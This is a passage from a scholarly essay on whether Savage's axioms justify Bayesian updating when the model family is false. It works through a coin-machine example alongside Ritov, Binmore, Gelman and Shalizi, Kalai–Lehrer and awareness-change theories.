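Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues start by assuming a decision-maker who satisfies P1 to P6 and also knows that the observations come from some model in a set M. The second assumption comes from Wald, who treated the set of possible distributions as a given of the decision problem, which the statistician has before any question of preference arises.

To connect M with Savage's axioms, they require her bets to respect it. Write q for a model in M, and q(A) for the probability it gives to event A. The condition, which they call order consistency, is

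if q(A) ≥ q(B) for every q in M, then she likes a bet on A at least as much as a bet on B for the same prize

They need it only for events B to which all the models give the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1. In the machine example, let B be the event that the first two presses differ. Both models give it probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. Let A be the event that the third and fourth presses match, which has probability 0.58 under both. She has to like the bet on A at least as much as the bet on B, whatever she thinks about which model is right.

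They prove that if M is finite, and every model in it allows the states to be divided finely enough, a person satisfies P1 to P6 and order consistency exactly when she ranks acts by

V(f) = Σ π(q) ∫ u(f(s)) dq(s)

where the sum is over the models in M. The integral is the expected utility of the act if q is the right model, and π(q) is her prior probability for q. A second result covers learning. Her preference given an event E, in Savage's sense, follows the same formula with each model conditioned on E and with π replaced by the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. This is the textbook procedure, derived from preferences.

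The prior is unique only if no model in M is a weighted combination of the others. Suppose M also contained a machine whose maker tosses a fair coin to decide between 0.3 and 0.7. Certainty in that model leads to the same bets as giving each of the original two a probability of one half, so preferences between bets on the presses could not distinguish the two priors. Their extension to infinite sets of models covers only countable ones, so it excludes the family of every chance from 0 to 1, which de Finetti's theorem does cover.

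Bissiri and colleagues' favourable case, in which the true family is known and the Bayesian update follows from Savage's axioms, now has a proof. The proof separates two premises that their sentence combines, axioms P1 to P6 and the correctness of the family. Savage did not have the second premise. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues state explicitly that an observer who watched the person choose but was unaware of M would recover only Savage's single probability over states.

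The derivation also needs less than the second premise states. If the decision-maker knows that M contains the process, then it does, because one can't know something false. But the derivation never uses that fact. It uses only order consistency, which concerns how she bets. If she takes 0.3 and 0.7 as given while the chance is 0.5, she will still value a one-pound ticket on the first two presses differing at 42 pence, and the formula will still describe her betting, although the ticket's real expected value is 50 pence. In *Model Uncertainty*, Marinacci (2015) calls the assumption that a true mechanism exists useful but generally unverifiable, and therefore metaphysical. If nobody can verify a premise, it can hardly be what separates rational from irrational choices.

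### An agent who is certain and wrong

We can test the truth reading with an analyst who sincerely believes that the chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, gives each value probability one half, and ranks acts by expected utility. Savage's theorem also works in reverse. Anyone who ranks acts this way satisfies P1 to P6, provided that her probability can divide any event as finely as needed. Hers can, because it is spread over all infinite sequences of tosses and gives each one probability zero. She also satisfies P7 if her utility is bounded. She then violates none of the axioms, and the check never used the real chance of heads, which is 0.5.

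Suppose she sees 52 heads in a hundred presses. The odds between her two values depend only on the surplus of heads over tails, which is four, so they are (0.7/0.3)⁴ to 1, or about 30 to 1, in favour of 0.7. She is now 97 per cent sure that the chance of heads is 0.7, although it isn't, and she values a one-pound ticket on the next head at 69 pence. If she is dynamically consistent and a consequentialist, she ought to set that price, given what she thought before. None of the premises distinguishes her from an analyst with the same preferences and record whose machine really does have a chance of 0.7. That analyst ought to name the same price, so the argument justifies both updates or neither.

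This refutes the truth reading as a claim about Savage's axioms. It also weakens the reason Bissiri and colleagues give for that reading, which is that a false family provides no connection between the data and θ. This analyst's own probability connects the two, because "θ = 0.7" stands for a certain long-run frequency and heads are evidence for it.

Economists separate truth from coherence in a similar way. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, asks what an outsider could conclude from watching people's opinions change. In Molavi's definition, people are Bayesian if they have a joint probability for the state and the signals they might receive, do not rule out signals that occur, and update by Bayes' rule. The joint probability need not be correct. In a well-known test of Bayesian updating, the average posterior across many people should equal the prior, but Molavi shows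 that this test also assumes they are right about how signals arise. Suppose many analysts with our family each press a machine whose chance is 0.6. Six in ten raise their probability for θ = 0.7 from 0.5 to 0.7, and four in ten lower it to 0.3, so the average posterior is 0.54 instead of 0.5. The analysts fail the test even though they all followed Bayes' rule.

The true process does matter to Molavi's definition, because it determines which signals people must not rule out, much as the derivation of Bayes' rule required that E not be null. Our analyst rules out a long-run frequency of 0.5, so she would fail this requirement on the full infinite sequence, but nobody will ever be able to condition on all of it.

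### Would she take the bet?

Unlike her, most users of parametric families know that the bell curve or the straight line is wrong, and they calculate with it anyway. To find out whether the probabilities they wrote down are what they believe, one can use the old method that Marinacci quotes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which is to "propose a bet, and see what are the lowest odds" the person will take.

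Richard Price, the minister who published Thomas Bayes's essay after Bayes's death, passed this test in 1763. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, describes a lottery calculation from the appendix Price added to the essay. After 110 draws in which blanks outnumbered prizes ten to one, Price put the chance that the true ratio lay between 9 to 1 and 11 to 1 at 0.2506. He meant the figure as a guide to betting. Ritov remarks that Price took his uniform prior seriously but had no argument for it that would justify the bet.

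The bet mentioned earlier, on between 45 and 55 per cent heads in 10,000 presses, has a probability of winning of less than one in 10²¹⁶ under either member of the analyst's family. A bet on 100 presses is a more practical test of her beliefs. The family gives between 45 and 55 heads a probability of about 0.0011, so a ticket that pays £100 if that happens should be worth 11 pence to her. If she would happily pay £20 for it, she doesn't hold the probability that the family and prior imply. Her preferences may still satisfy the axioms, but then Savage's theorem represents them by some other probability. She should condition that probability, and the theorem doesn't support the posterior she computed from the family.

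The two can be far apart even if her doubts are small. Suppose she really gives a chance of 0.5 a probability of 1 per cent and splits the rest equally between 0.3 and 0.7. Before she sees any data, this makes little difference, and the hundred-pound ticket is worth 84 pence to her instead of 11. Then 52 of the first hundred presses give heads. This result is more than a thousand times as probable under 0.5 as under 0.7, so her own conditional probability for 0.5 rises from 1 per cent to 96 per cent. She should now value a one-pound ticket on the next head at 51 pence, whereas under the working model she would value it at 69. A doubt she might have thought too slight to model now determines her valuation almost entirely, because the observed frequency is close to 0.5 and the family contains only 0.3 and 0.7.

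P3 and P4 keep her ranking of prizes the same in every state, but *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the axioms don't imply that her utilities are the same. If her utilities vary, other probabilities fit her choices equally well, so her choices alone can't test whether Savage's number measures her actual degree of belief. The test of the family still works, because each of these probabilities can be obtained from any other by reweighting the states with positive numbers, which keeps a probability of zero at zero. The long-run frequencies she has ruled out are therefore the same under all of them, even though the probability of heads differs.

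### A limited number of presses

The belief reading requires too much in one respect. De Finetti's theorem is about an infinite sequence, but the analyst may care about ten presses or only two. To bet on those, she needs the predictive distribution, the probabilities that the family and prior together give to future observations. She can hold these probabilities without believing the family.

For example, a colleague thinks the machine is fair with probability 0.84, stuck on heads with probability 0.08 and stuck on tails with probability 0.08. Her probability for two heads is 0.84 × 0.25 + 0.08, or 0.29, and for a head and then a tail it is 0.21. The analyst assigns the same probabilities, so after a head on the first press the colleague also moves to 0.58 for heads on the second. The two agree on every bet about the first two presses, although they share no opinion about θ. They also agree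 about three presses but not about four, since the analyst gives four heads a probability of about 0.124 and the colleague about 0.133.

Someone certain that the chance θ is either 0.3 or 0.7 cannot agree on all bets about four presses with someone whose prior puts weight on other values. Those bets fix the average of (θ − 0.3)²(θ − 0.7)² under the prior, and that average is zero only if all the weight is on 0.3 and 0.7. Larger families allow agreement over more presses. A person with a uniform prior over every chance from 0 to 1 agrees on all bets about ten presses with somebody who is certain that the chance is one of six particular values, if the six have suitable weights.

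Opinions about ten presses also don't settle what anyone expects afterwards. The analyst might accept the family's odds for the next ten presses but expect an engineer to make the machine fair after that. Her endless sequence is then not exchangeable, and de Finetti's theorem doesn't apply to it. Even exchangeable opinions about a short run need not be mixtures of independent draws. If a bag holds one ticket marked heads and one marked tails, and she draws both, the two orders are equally likely but two heads are impossible. No mixture of independent draws gives those probabilities. This exception matters less if the run is part of a longer exchangeable one. Poirier cites a bound by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman. For K results out of N that are exchangeable together, some mixture comes within 2K/N of the person's probabilities. With ten presses out of 10,000, the error is at most 0.002.

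So the condition on belief should be about the predictive distribution for whatever is at stake. If an analyst would accept the family's odds on everything that could happen in the presses she bets on, Savage's theorem and the two conditions on later preferences support her updated predictions, and θ is a device for computing them. De Finetti, in a passage that Marinacci quotes, allowed that the probability of a law could be a useful "mental intermediary" for reaching the probability of some fact. But this argument helps only people whose model gives odds they would accept. It doesn't help an analyst who privately thinks the machine is fair, even over ten presses, because a one-pound ticket on exactly five heads is worth 10 pence under the family and she would pay about 25.

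### Ritov's objection

Ritov, a statistician at the University of Michigan, denies that Savage's reasoning leads to the statistician's posterior at all. He accepts the mathematics but disputes what people conclude from it. He first observes that nothing in Savage's argument implies that the weights in the expected utility express the agent's beliefs about the world.

Ritov then asks when the Bayesian is supposed to apply Savage's axioms. She might apply them before seeing the data, to choose a procedure, which is a rule that assigns an act to each possible data set. In that case, Ritov thinks, the axioms add little to Wald's result that every procedure worth considering is Bayesian for some prior, or nearly so, and a prior chosen to produce a good procedure need not be anyone's opinion. Or she might apply them after seeing the data, to choose an act. The axioms then give her a probability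 to use at that moment. But Ritov writes of the agent that "nothing compels him" to relate what he does after one data set to what he would do after another. The posterior is a rule that covers all the data sets together, so it is more than the axioms contain.

The second half is correct about P1 to P7 on their own, and it is the gap that Hacking found. The usual reply is to add dynamic consistency and consequentialism, which tie a person's preferences after each data set to the same earlier preferences and so to one another. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues explicitly state these as two separate conditions. They also distinguish the preference a person actually has after a run of observations from the conditional preference that Savage defines using her initial preferences. Ritov suggests that someone who reasons from the data in hand should ignore data that never occurred, which consequentialism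 already lets her do.

But this reply works only for a person who had preferences before seeing the data. A statistician who picks a convenient prior after looking at the results has no earlier preferences for dynamic consistency to preserve, so Ritov's objection still applies to her.

Ritov seems to concede too little about procedures. Wald's theorem supplies a prior for each good procedure, possibly a different one each time, whereas Savage's theorem supplies one probability for all of a person's choices. Ritov complains that practising Bayesians use different priors for different questions about the same data, and says one might expect more consistency from them. Savage's axioms are a reason to expect it, because someone whose preferences satisfied them all could not switch priors between questions.

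Ritov's main example is a survey. Each of many people has an unknown probability of answering yes, and the statistician wants the average of these probabilities. She samples each person with a known probability that varies from person to person. The honest Bayesian believes that the sampling probabilities are unrelated to the answers, so she more or less takes the mean of the answers she gets. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator instead weights each answer by the inverse of the person's probability of selection. Suppose that half of the people say yes with probability 0.6 and are sampled with probability 0.6, and that both probabilities are 0.4 for the other half. The true average is 0.5. As the survey grows, the plain mean approaches 0.52 and the weighted estimate approaches 0.5. With 10,000 people, the plain mean's error of 0.02 is already almost three times the ordinary sampling error.

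A Bayesian can find a prior that reproduces the weighted estimate. Ritov argues that this prior would contradict her beliefs about the answers and the sampling, so she would have a Bayesian computation without a Bayesian justification. But the example doesn't show a failure in Savage's reasoning. If she is truly certain that the answers and the sampling are unrelated, she is another coherent agent who is mistaken. If she isn't certain, the prior she wrote down never represented her beliefs, and a bet would have revealed the mismatch.

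Ritov is more persuasive about how often the second case arises. Priors over thousands of parameters have implications that easily go unnoticed. Suppose a statistician knows nothing in particular about 10,000 unknown quantities between −1 and 1. If she treats them as independent and uniform, her seemingly modest prior gives odds of more than 50,000 to 1 that the average of the first 5,000 lies within 0.05 of the average of the rest. He asks whether we are "really committed to these implications". Hardly anyone would bet at such odds on quantities they know nothing about, and a statistician who wouldn't is using her prior as a working model, even if she calls it something else.

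## Small worlds and the attempt to include every possibility

The analyst's family of two leaves out the machine she actually has. One remedy is to list more possibilities, ideally all of them, but Savage did not think a person could go very far in this direction. He summed up his approach in the proverb "Look before you leap" and the rival approach in "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken literally, the first proverb would have a person make a single decision in her life, how to live it, after thinking through everything that might happen. Sam Savage (2020), in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, quotes both proverbs from his father's book, along with the admission that planning a picnic or playing chess by the first is "utterly beyond our power".

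### Small worlds inside the grand world

Savage calls the full set of states the grand world, where each state specifies everything that could matter to the person. A small world is a coarser set that she uses for one decision. Each small-world state is a group of grand-world states that she chooses not to distinguish. For example, "heads on the next press" includes states in which it rains tomorrow and states in which it stays dry.

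Consequences become coarser too. In Savage's example, which *サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)* (園 2000) reprints with a Japanese commentary, a man called Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. The convertible's value to Jones depends on whether he gets the long holiday in warm country he hopes for, and on whether illness in the family leaves him short of money. So although owning the convertible looks like a definite outcome, in the grand world it is an act with uncertain results.

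This creates a technical problem. Suppose that Jones's choices between small-world acts satisfy all seven axioms. They then reveal a small-world probability, Q, but Q may differ from his grand-world probability, P. For any small-world event B, and any two prizes g and h of which he prefers h, Savage showed that

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

Here E(h − g) is the average advantage of h over g in grand-world utility, and E(h − g | B) is the same average given B. The two probabilities agree only if these averages are equal. Savage called a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies the axioms, and a microcosm if the two probabilities also agree.

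Suppose Jones thinks a dry summer and a wet one equally likely. A convertible is worth 8 units of utility to him in a dry summer and 2 in a wet one, so 5 on average, and getting nothing is worth 0. He considers lottery tickets whose only prizes are the convertible and nothing. He prefers the car to nothing in either kind of summer, so P3 holds, and P4 holds automatically with only two prizes. Adding a few imagined coin tosses satisfies P6. His choices satisfy every axiom, but the probability of a dry summer inferred from them is 0.5 × 8/5, or 0.8.

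Jones's choices still reflect what he wants, but errors arise when the numbers are used elsewhere. An observer who reads 0.8 as his opinion about the weather is mistaken. Jones himself can go wrong if he multiplies his actual probability of 0.5 by the car's average value. He would then value a ticket that wins in a dry summer at 2.5, when it is really worth 4, and would give it up for one that wins with a known chance of 0.6, which is worth 3. Conditioning does not remove the mismatch. If a forecast doubles the odds of a dry summer, his actual odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, while the odds inferred from his bets go from 4:1 to 8:1.

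A cash prize worth the same in any summer would expose the problem, because his bets for cash would imply a probability of 0.5, his bets for the car would imply 0.8, and P4 would fail. Savage saw that two prizes of constant value would guarantee agreement. He also saw that knowing a prize has constant value requires taking the grand world seriously, which the small world was meant to avoid. He thought the danger of being misled was remote, but he found no usable test for it and called this "ground for caution". He felt safest about lotteries with numbered tickets, since the number drawn ordinarily doesn't affect what a car is worth to anyone, and bets on the machine seem equally safe.

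Savage's small worlds are coarse, but they don't exclude anything, because the true state always belongs to one of the groups. A false parametric family does exclude possibilities. The analyst's list of states contains all the infinite sequences of heads and tails, so it is complete unless the machine can jam, but her probability over that list rules out a long-run frequency of 0.5. Savage's permission to simplify therefore doesn't let her ignore a possibility that she takes seriously. Simplifying also limits what she can learn from. If she hears that an engineer has opened the casing, she can't condition her small-world probability on the news, because no set of sequences expresses it.

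### How far the axioms reach

The economist Ken Binmore centres his reading of Savage on the restriction to small worlds. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore 2017) points out that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory where one cannot take account of every possibility before deciding. Binmore concludes that economists have no foundation for equating rational learning with Bayesian updating in every situation.

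Binmore's argument depends on where a prior comes from. In his reconstruction, a person called Alice imagines each course that events might take and asks what probabilities her gut feeling would then suggest. The answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them until they satisfy the axioms, giving more weight to the judgements she trusts more. Bayes' rule then reproduces all the adjusted judgements from a single prior, and serves as a bookkeeping device that saves her from memorizing them. This is easy for two presses of the machine, but for ten she must consider 1,024 complete records, and she cannot do it at all for a science whose future concepts nobody can guess. If something happens that she never thought through, he argues, it would be foolish of her not to think again, and she may reasonably arrive at different probabilities from those Bayes' rule would have given.

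This reading is open to question as history. Savage wrote that the single lifelong decision had, in principle, guided his whole argument, and he judged small worlds by their agreement with the grand one. He seems to have thought the axioms were correct for the grand world but impossible to apply fully there. Chess is a difficult case for Binmore, who exempts game theory, arguing that a game is a small world almost by definition. The rules of chess are short and complete, yet Savage gave it as an example of a task beyond us. The obstacle is the work of thinking ahead, which can be enormous even when the possibilities are definite.

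The argument is stronger when applied to updating. Dynamic consistency requires a person to keep to her earlier preferences, and she has none about a situation she never considered. She must therefore have considered the situation beforehand, but her model need not be true. Binmore himself stresses that Savage's theory is about consistency, not accuracy. He also doesn't object when statisticians defend a prior by its record in similar problems.

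Glenn Shafer allows the calculation in more cases but gives its result less authority. In *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986), he argues that people construct their probabilities, their preferences and the small worlds in which they judge both. On his account, an expected-utility analysis compares the problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. For the machine, the comparison is with someone who draws one of two machines at random from a bag, knowing that their chances of heads are 0.3 and 0.7. The analogy can be good or bad, and sometimes another argument is better. A family therefore doesn't have to be true or believed, as long as the comparison is apt, but the axioms no longer oblige anyone to accept the answer.

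In *Rationality of Belief* (2004), Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler go further and argue that satisfying the axioms is neither sufficient nor always necessary for rational belief. They imagine a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates by Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors aren't intelligent enough to appreciate him. He is deluded, even though he violates no axiom. His case is similar to that of the analyst who is certain of 0.3 or 0.7, but more alarming.

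Their argument against requiring the axioms concerns ignorance. Suppose you have tossed one coin a thousand times and seen 500 heads, and a stranger hands you another coin you know nothing about. If you must assign each coin a single probability of heads, you will probably choose one half for both, although only the first figure rests on evidence. Including the evidence in the description of the state does not help. If the states include everything you might ever learn, the prior must express your opinions before you learned any of it, and you have nothing to base it on.

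*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) contrasts states that a problem supplies with states that a theorist constructs. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow. The three possible colours allow eight win-or-lose bets, and anyone can imagine being offered all eight. In another example, there are two urns, and a person can bet on black or red from whichever urn she likes, so she has four bets to choose from. But applying P2 requires states that specify a draw from both urns, which gives four states and sixteen conceivable bets. She will draw from only one urn, so she will never find out which state obtained. Gilboa and colleagues think that someone may reasonably prefer violating P2 here to inventing a probability in order to satisfy it.

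Bets on the machine's presses are natural ones, since the display settles them. Gilboa and colleagues likewise accept assigning probabilities in modest problems, especially if similar problems have come up before. Chew and Sagi (2008), in *Small worlds*, develop a related idea, in which a person has probabilities within a self-contained collection of comparable events. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, objects that some critics apply a double standard, faulting probabilistic methods for failing in the grand world while praising a rival for its treatment of small ones. That is a fair defence against a rival theory, but it does not help the analyst decide whether her own small world is good enough.

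These arguments make it harder to escape misspecification by listing more possibilities. A longer list is more likely to contain the truth, but the analyst has weaker grounds for any particular prior on it.

### Adding "none of the above"

The simplest way to complete a list of hypotheses is to add a catch-all, such as "some other model". This technically answers Barnard's objection that nobody can enumerate every hypothesis, because the probabilities now add up to one. But Bayes' rule also needs a likelihood for each hypothesis, and "some other model" does not specify one.

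Suppose the analyst gives the catch-all a probability of 1 per cent, splits the rest equally between 0.3 and 0.7, and sees 52 heads in a hundred presses. Her updated probabilities depend on what she takes the catch-all to cover.

| Meaning of "some other model" | Its probability after the data | Value of a £1 ticket on the next head |
|---|---|---|
| The chance is 0.5 | 96 per cent | 51p |
| The chance is anywhere from 0 to 1, all values equally probable | 75 per cent | 56p |
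| The chance is 0.1 or 0.9, equally probable | Less than one in 10¹⁹ | 69p |

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi warn against treating the catch-all as a small technical fix. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2011), they note that even if one could calculate the catch-all's likelihood, including it would generally change the posterior substantially. The table supports their point. She still has to specify the missing models, because the answer depends on what they are.

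The British statistician Dennis Lindley recommended adding specific models as one thinks of them, which he called extending the conversation. Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, defend the practice on the grounds that adding a model doesn't change the ratios between the old models' probabilities. After 52 heads, the odds on 0.7 against 0.3 stay at about 30 to 1 when she adds a model with a chance of 0.5.

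The ratios are unaffected, but few decisions depend on them alone. Her price for the next head falls from 69 pence to 51 if the fair machine had a prior probability of 1 per cent. If its prior was one in a million, its posterior probability is only 0.2 per cent and the price hardly moves. So she needs to know what weight she would have given a fair machine before she saw the data, and if she first thought of it on seeing 52 heads, there may be no such weight. She can choose one now, perhaps sensibly, but dynamic consistency does not determine which, because she had no earlier preference that depended on it.

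### Priors over every distribution

Statisticians can try to include every possibility from the start. This is easy if the analyst is sure that the order of the presses is uninformative. She spreads her prior evenly over every chance of heads from 0 to 1, and after 52 heads in a hundred presses, her probability for another head is 53/102, or about 0.52. David Freedman proved in 1963 that when trials are independent, with fixed chances and finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior converges to the true chances if the prior puts some weight near them. An even spread meets that condition whatever the machine's chance of heads.

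Measurements that can take any value are harder to handle because they have far more possible distributions. A nonparametric prior spreads probability over all or nearly all of these distributions, rather than over a family with a few parameters. Persi Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that updating can still go wrong with such a prior, even though it seems to leave no room for misspecification. They considered measurements of an unknown quantity, with errors whose distribution was known only to be symmetric. Their prior on that distribution was of a standard nonparametric kind, the Dirichlet process, which starts from a guessed shape and allows departures from it in every direction. For a guess with heavy tails, they found true error distributions for which the posterior never settles on the quantity, however many measurements arrive, and is drawn towards wrong values instead. Roughly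 speaking, the guess keeps acting like a fixed likelihood even when there are enough data that it should have been corrected. This does not happen with other guesses, such as a bell curve.

The analyst would get no warning from her own probabilities. A theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949 implies, under mild conditions, that a Bayesian is certain her posterior will converge on the truth. But this certainty is only her own belief, and it covers only cases to which her prior gives positive probability. Gelman and Shalizi point out that someone whose prior excludes the truth still believes the theorem applies to her, and gives probability zero to the data that would show otherwise. Diaconis and Freedman's example is subtler, because their prior puts weight in every neighbourhood of the true distribution, yet the failure still falls in a set of probability zero.

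All of this still assumes independent measurements. Without that assumption, no prior can give positive weight to every possible rule for producing the results. Whatever models the analyst includes, her prior and models together give one probability for heads on each press, given the results so far. A machine could give tails whenever this probability is at least one half, and heads otherwise. She would never give the actual result a probability above one half, so her probability for the first n results would be at most 1/2ⁿ. If her prior gave this machine's rule a positive weight w, that probability could never fall below w. But 1/2ⁿ eventually falls below any positive w, so her prior must give the rule zero weight. Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to design a universal inductive method.

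Nobody is likely to build such a machine. But an opponent who studies the analyst's habits has a reason to behave like one.

### A grain of truth

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved game theory's best-known positive result about people who learn about one another while each tries to do well. In their model, players repeat the same game forever, choosing from finitely many actions at each stage. Each player sees every past action and knows her own payoffs, but may not know anyone else's. She starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays whatever maximizes her expected discounted payoff.

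The theorem needs one further premise, which links the priors to what the players really do. Any event that has positive probability under the strategies in use must have positive probability under each player's beliefs. A simple way to guarantee this is a grain of truth, which means that a player's prior gives some positive weight λ to the strategies the others are actually using. Write Q for the true probabilities of the course of play, P for hers, and R for what the rest of her prior implies. Then

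P = λQ + (1 − λ)R

so P(A) is at least λQ(A) for every event A. Her total expected loss in log probability, compared with someone who knows Q, can never exceed log(1/λ). With a grain of 1 per cent this is about 4.6, however long the game lasts. An error of fixed size that kept recurring would eventually cost more than that, so her predictions must approach the truth. Kalai and Lehrer conclude that play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain much by changing strategy alone.

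The same inequality limits the loss of an analyst who gives a 1 per cent probability to the machine being fair. If she gives that possibility zero probability, her loss grows without limit, by about 0.087 per press.

In 1997, John Nachbar asked whether players could count on their beliefs containing a grain of truth. He supposed that each player has a set of conventional strategies, which the other player takes seriously, and imposed three requirements. First, whenever both play conventional strategies, each learns to predict the other. Second, the sets are rich and treat the players alike, so that if one player can follow a certain rule, the other can follow a simple variation on it. Third, each player's set contains a strategy that is optimal for her. He showed that for a large class of games, no beliefs meet all three requirements.

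Matching pennies shows why. Anna and Ben each display a coin, and Anna wins if the faces match, while Ben wins if they differ. Suppose Anna's optimal strategy is conventional. It is a rule for choosing her next face from the results so far, so Ben's set includes the variation "work out Anna's next face and show the opposite". If Ben plays this variation, Anna loses every round. By the requirement on learning, she comes to predict his play. She could then win by matching the face she predicts, so her losing strategy was not optimal.

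A grain of truth is still possible under Nachbar's result. If each player is certain that the other tosses a fair coin, and each does so, both beliefs are true and both strategies are optimal. But the players haven't learned anything, and each takes a very narrow set of possibilities seriously. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein escaped the conflict in another way, with a large class of strategies that contains its own optimal responses. These strategies consult an idealized oracle that answers some questions at random and that no ordinary program can reproduce exactly. Nachbar's result matters most when the thing one is learning about is also learning and optimizing. The machine isn't learning about the analyst or optimizing in response to her, so she can reasonably worry less about the result.

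### Possibilities that nobody listed

If no list of possibilities is sure to be complete, a theory of learning should cover what happens when a new one turns up. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) treats a situation as a large world when the learner has not anticipated every relevant aspect of it, and examines learning procedures that allow for new concepts.

In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they call reverse Bayesianism. When new possibilities are added, the rule keeps the ratios among the probabilities of the old ones unchanged, just as conditioning does for the possibilities that remain when others are removed. Suppose the analyst thinks heads and tails are equally probable on the next press, and then learns that the machine can jam. If she gives a jam a probability of 0.1, heads and tails should each drop to 0.45.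 Like Savage, Karni and Vierø derive their rule from conditions on preferences, though they also assume lotteries with known chances.

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, reaches a similar rule without such lotteries. He distinguishes two ways a person's concepts can fall short. A planner choosing a site for a nuclear plant on an island may treat a tsunami as a single possibility without asking which side it will come from, so the planner's states are too coarse. Or the planner may not think of tsunamis at all, so the states are not exhaustive. Outcomes can also be too coarse or not exhaustive. Dietrich proves from six axioms that a person maximizes expected utility at every level of awareness, and that her probabilities and utilities follow three rules as her awareness changes. Probabilities of events she already recognized keep their ratios. Utilities of outcomes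 she already recognized change at most in their zero and unit. Finally, enough events, representing known risks, keep the same probability throughout. If awareness never changes, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

This helps the axiomatic approach deal with the unforeseen, but less than the analyst needs. The rule about ratios does not determine how much probability a new possibility should get, and applying it depends on what counts as new. Suppose she has seen no data and decides to move half of her prior probability to the hypothesis that θ, the chance of heads, is 0.5. Her probabilities for two heads and for a head followed by a tail change from 0.29 and 0.21 to 0.27 and 0.23. She already recognized both events, so under the rule their ratio should not have changed. The rule allows the change only if θ is part of the states. In that case "two heads with a chance of 0.5" is a new event,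 and the old events, which involve other values of θ, keep their ratios. Unlike a jam, which is a new thing that can happen, a new model is usually a new opinion about things she already knew could happen, and the theories of growing awareness do not directly cover that.

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva 2010) describes how an agent changes her opinion when she has several theories, each a full set of probabilities, and a weight for each theory. She acts on the theory with the most weight. When news arrives, if that theory gave it a probability above some threshold, she updates the theory by Bayes' rule. If the probability was at or below the threshold, she reconsiders all her theories, updates their weights by Bayes' rule, adopts the theory that now has the most weight, and updates that theory on the news.

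Suppose the analyst gives a weight of 0.9 to the theory that the chance of heads is 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, and 0.1 to the theory that it is 0.5. She learns that between 45 and 55 of a hundred presses gave heads. Under the leading theory, the probability of this was about 0.0011, which is below her threshold of 0.01, so she reconsiders. Under the 0.5 theory it was 0.73. After updating, that theory has about 99 per cent of the weight, so she switches to it.

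To derive this behaviour, Ortoleva replaces dynamic consistency with a condition on cycles of beliefs, which he calls dynamic coherence. For example, suppose that learning A would make the agent sure of B, learning B would make her sure of C, and learning C would make her sure of A. Then her preferences after learning A and after learning C must be the same. The condition also applies to news that had probability zero, for which Bayes' rule is undefined. Foster and Young had already studied players who test their beliefs about their opponents and discard those that fail, and Ortoleva adds an account of how to choose the replacement.

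The scheme describes how some people behave, and it is partly meant to fit evidence that people overreact to surprising news, but it is harder to defend as a standard of rationality. An ordinary Bayesian with the same weights would have averaged the two theories from the start and valued a ticket paying £100 on 45 to 55 heads at about £7.40, whereas Ortoleva's agent values it at 11 pence until the surprise arrives. Whether news crosses the threshold also depends on how it is described. Under the leading theory, no sequence of 20 presses has a probability above 0.0004, so any full record of 20 presses counts as a shock. And the agent can only switch to a theory already in her collection.

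### Checking a model from outside

Gelman and Shalizi describe model checking as something that does not need an alternative in advance. They distinguish the scientist from an imaginary Bayesian agent who is certain that some member of the model family is exactly right and learns only by conditioning. The scientist uses the agent to work out a model's consequences, then compares them with the data. She simulates new data sets from the updated model and checks whether the real data look like them. For some feature T of the data, she can calculate the probability, under the model, of a value at least as extreme as the one observed.

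For the family of two, after 52 heads in a hundred presses, a natural feature to check is how close the count of heads is to fifty, because both members predict a count far from fifty. The updated model gives a probability of about 0.00012, or one in 8,600, that a new run of a hundred presses would produce a count within two of fifty, as the observed run did. The family therefore fits the data badly. Conditioning could not have revealed this, because it only moves probability between 0.3 and 0.7.

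Gelman's research on American voting is an example of this method. He and his colleagues began with a model in which richer people were more likely to vote Republican, by the same amount in every state, while the states differed in their overall leanings. When they graphed the survey answers against the fitted curves, they saw that the model was wrong. They then let the effect of income vary between states, and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true. Gelman and Shalizi also treat the prior as an assumption to test, like the rest of the model. They say that most statisticians do not believe their models, so a prior cannot express their real beliefs about the parameters.

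Whether discarding the model family is consistent with Savage's axioms depends on whether the analyst believed the family. If she did, she had preferences about what to do after 52 heads, and discarding the family breaks a plan she had judged best. That violates dynamic consistency, although Weinstein's result suggests that someone who rarely does this exposes herself only to small sure losses. If the family was a working model, its posterior never represented her preferences, so she breaks no plan by discarding it. She knows from the check that 69 pence is a bad price for a bet on the next head, but she cannot work out a better one until she writes down another model.

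## Which promises of success need a true model

An analyst who pays 69 pence for a one-pound ticket on a machine that gives heads half the time has violated none of Savage's axioms, but she will lose money on average. On the success reading, which concerns losses like hers, updating is sure to give good results only if the family contains the data-generating process. Several well-known theorems connect Bayes' rule with good results, but they use different definitions of "good" and differ in where, if anywhere, they require a true model.

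### Success by her own lights

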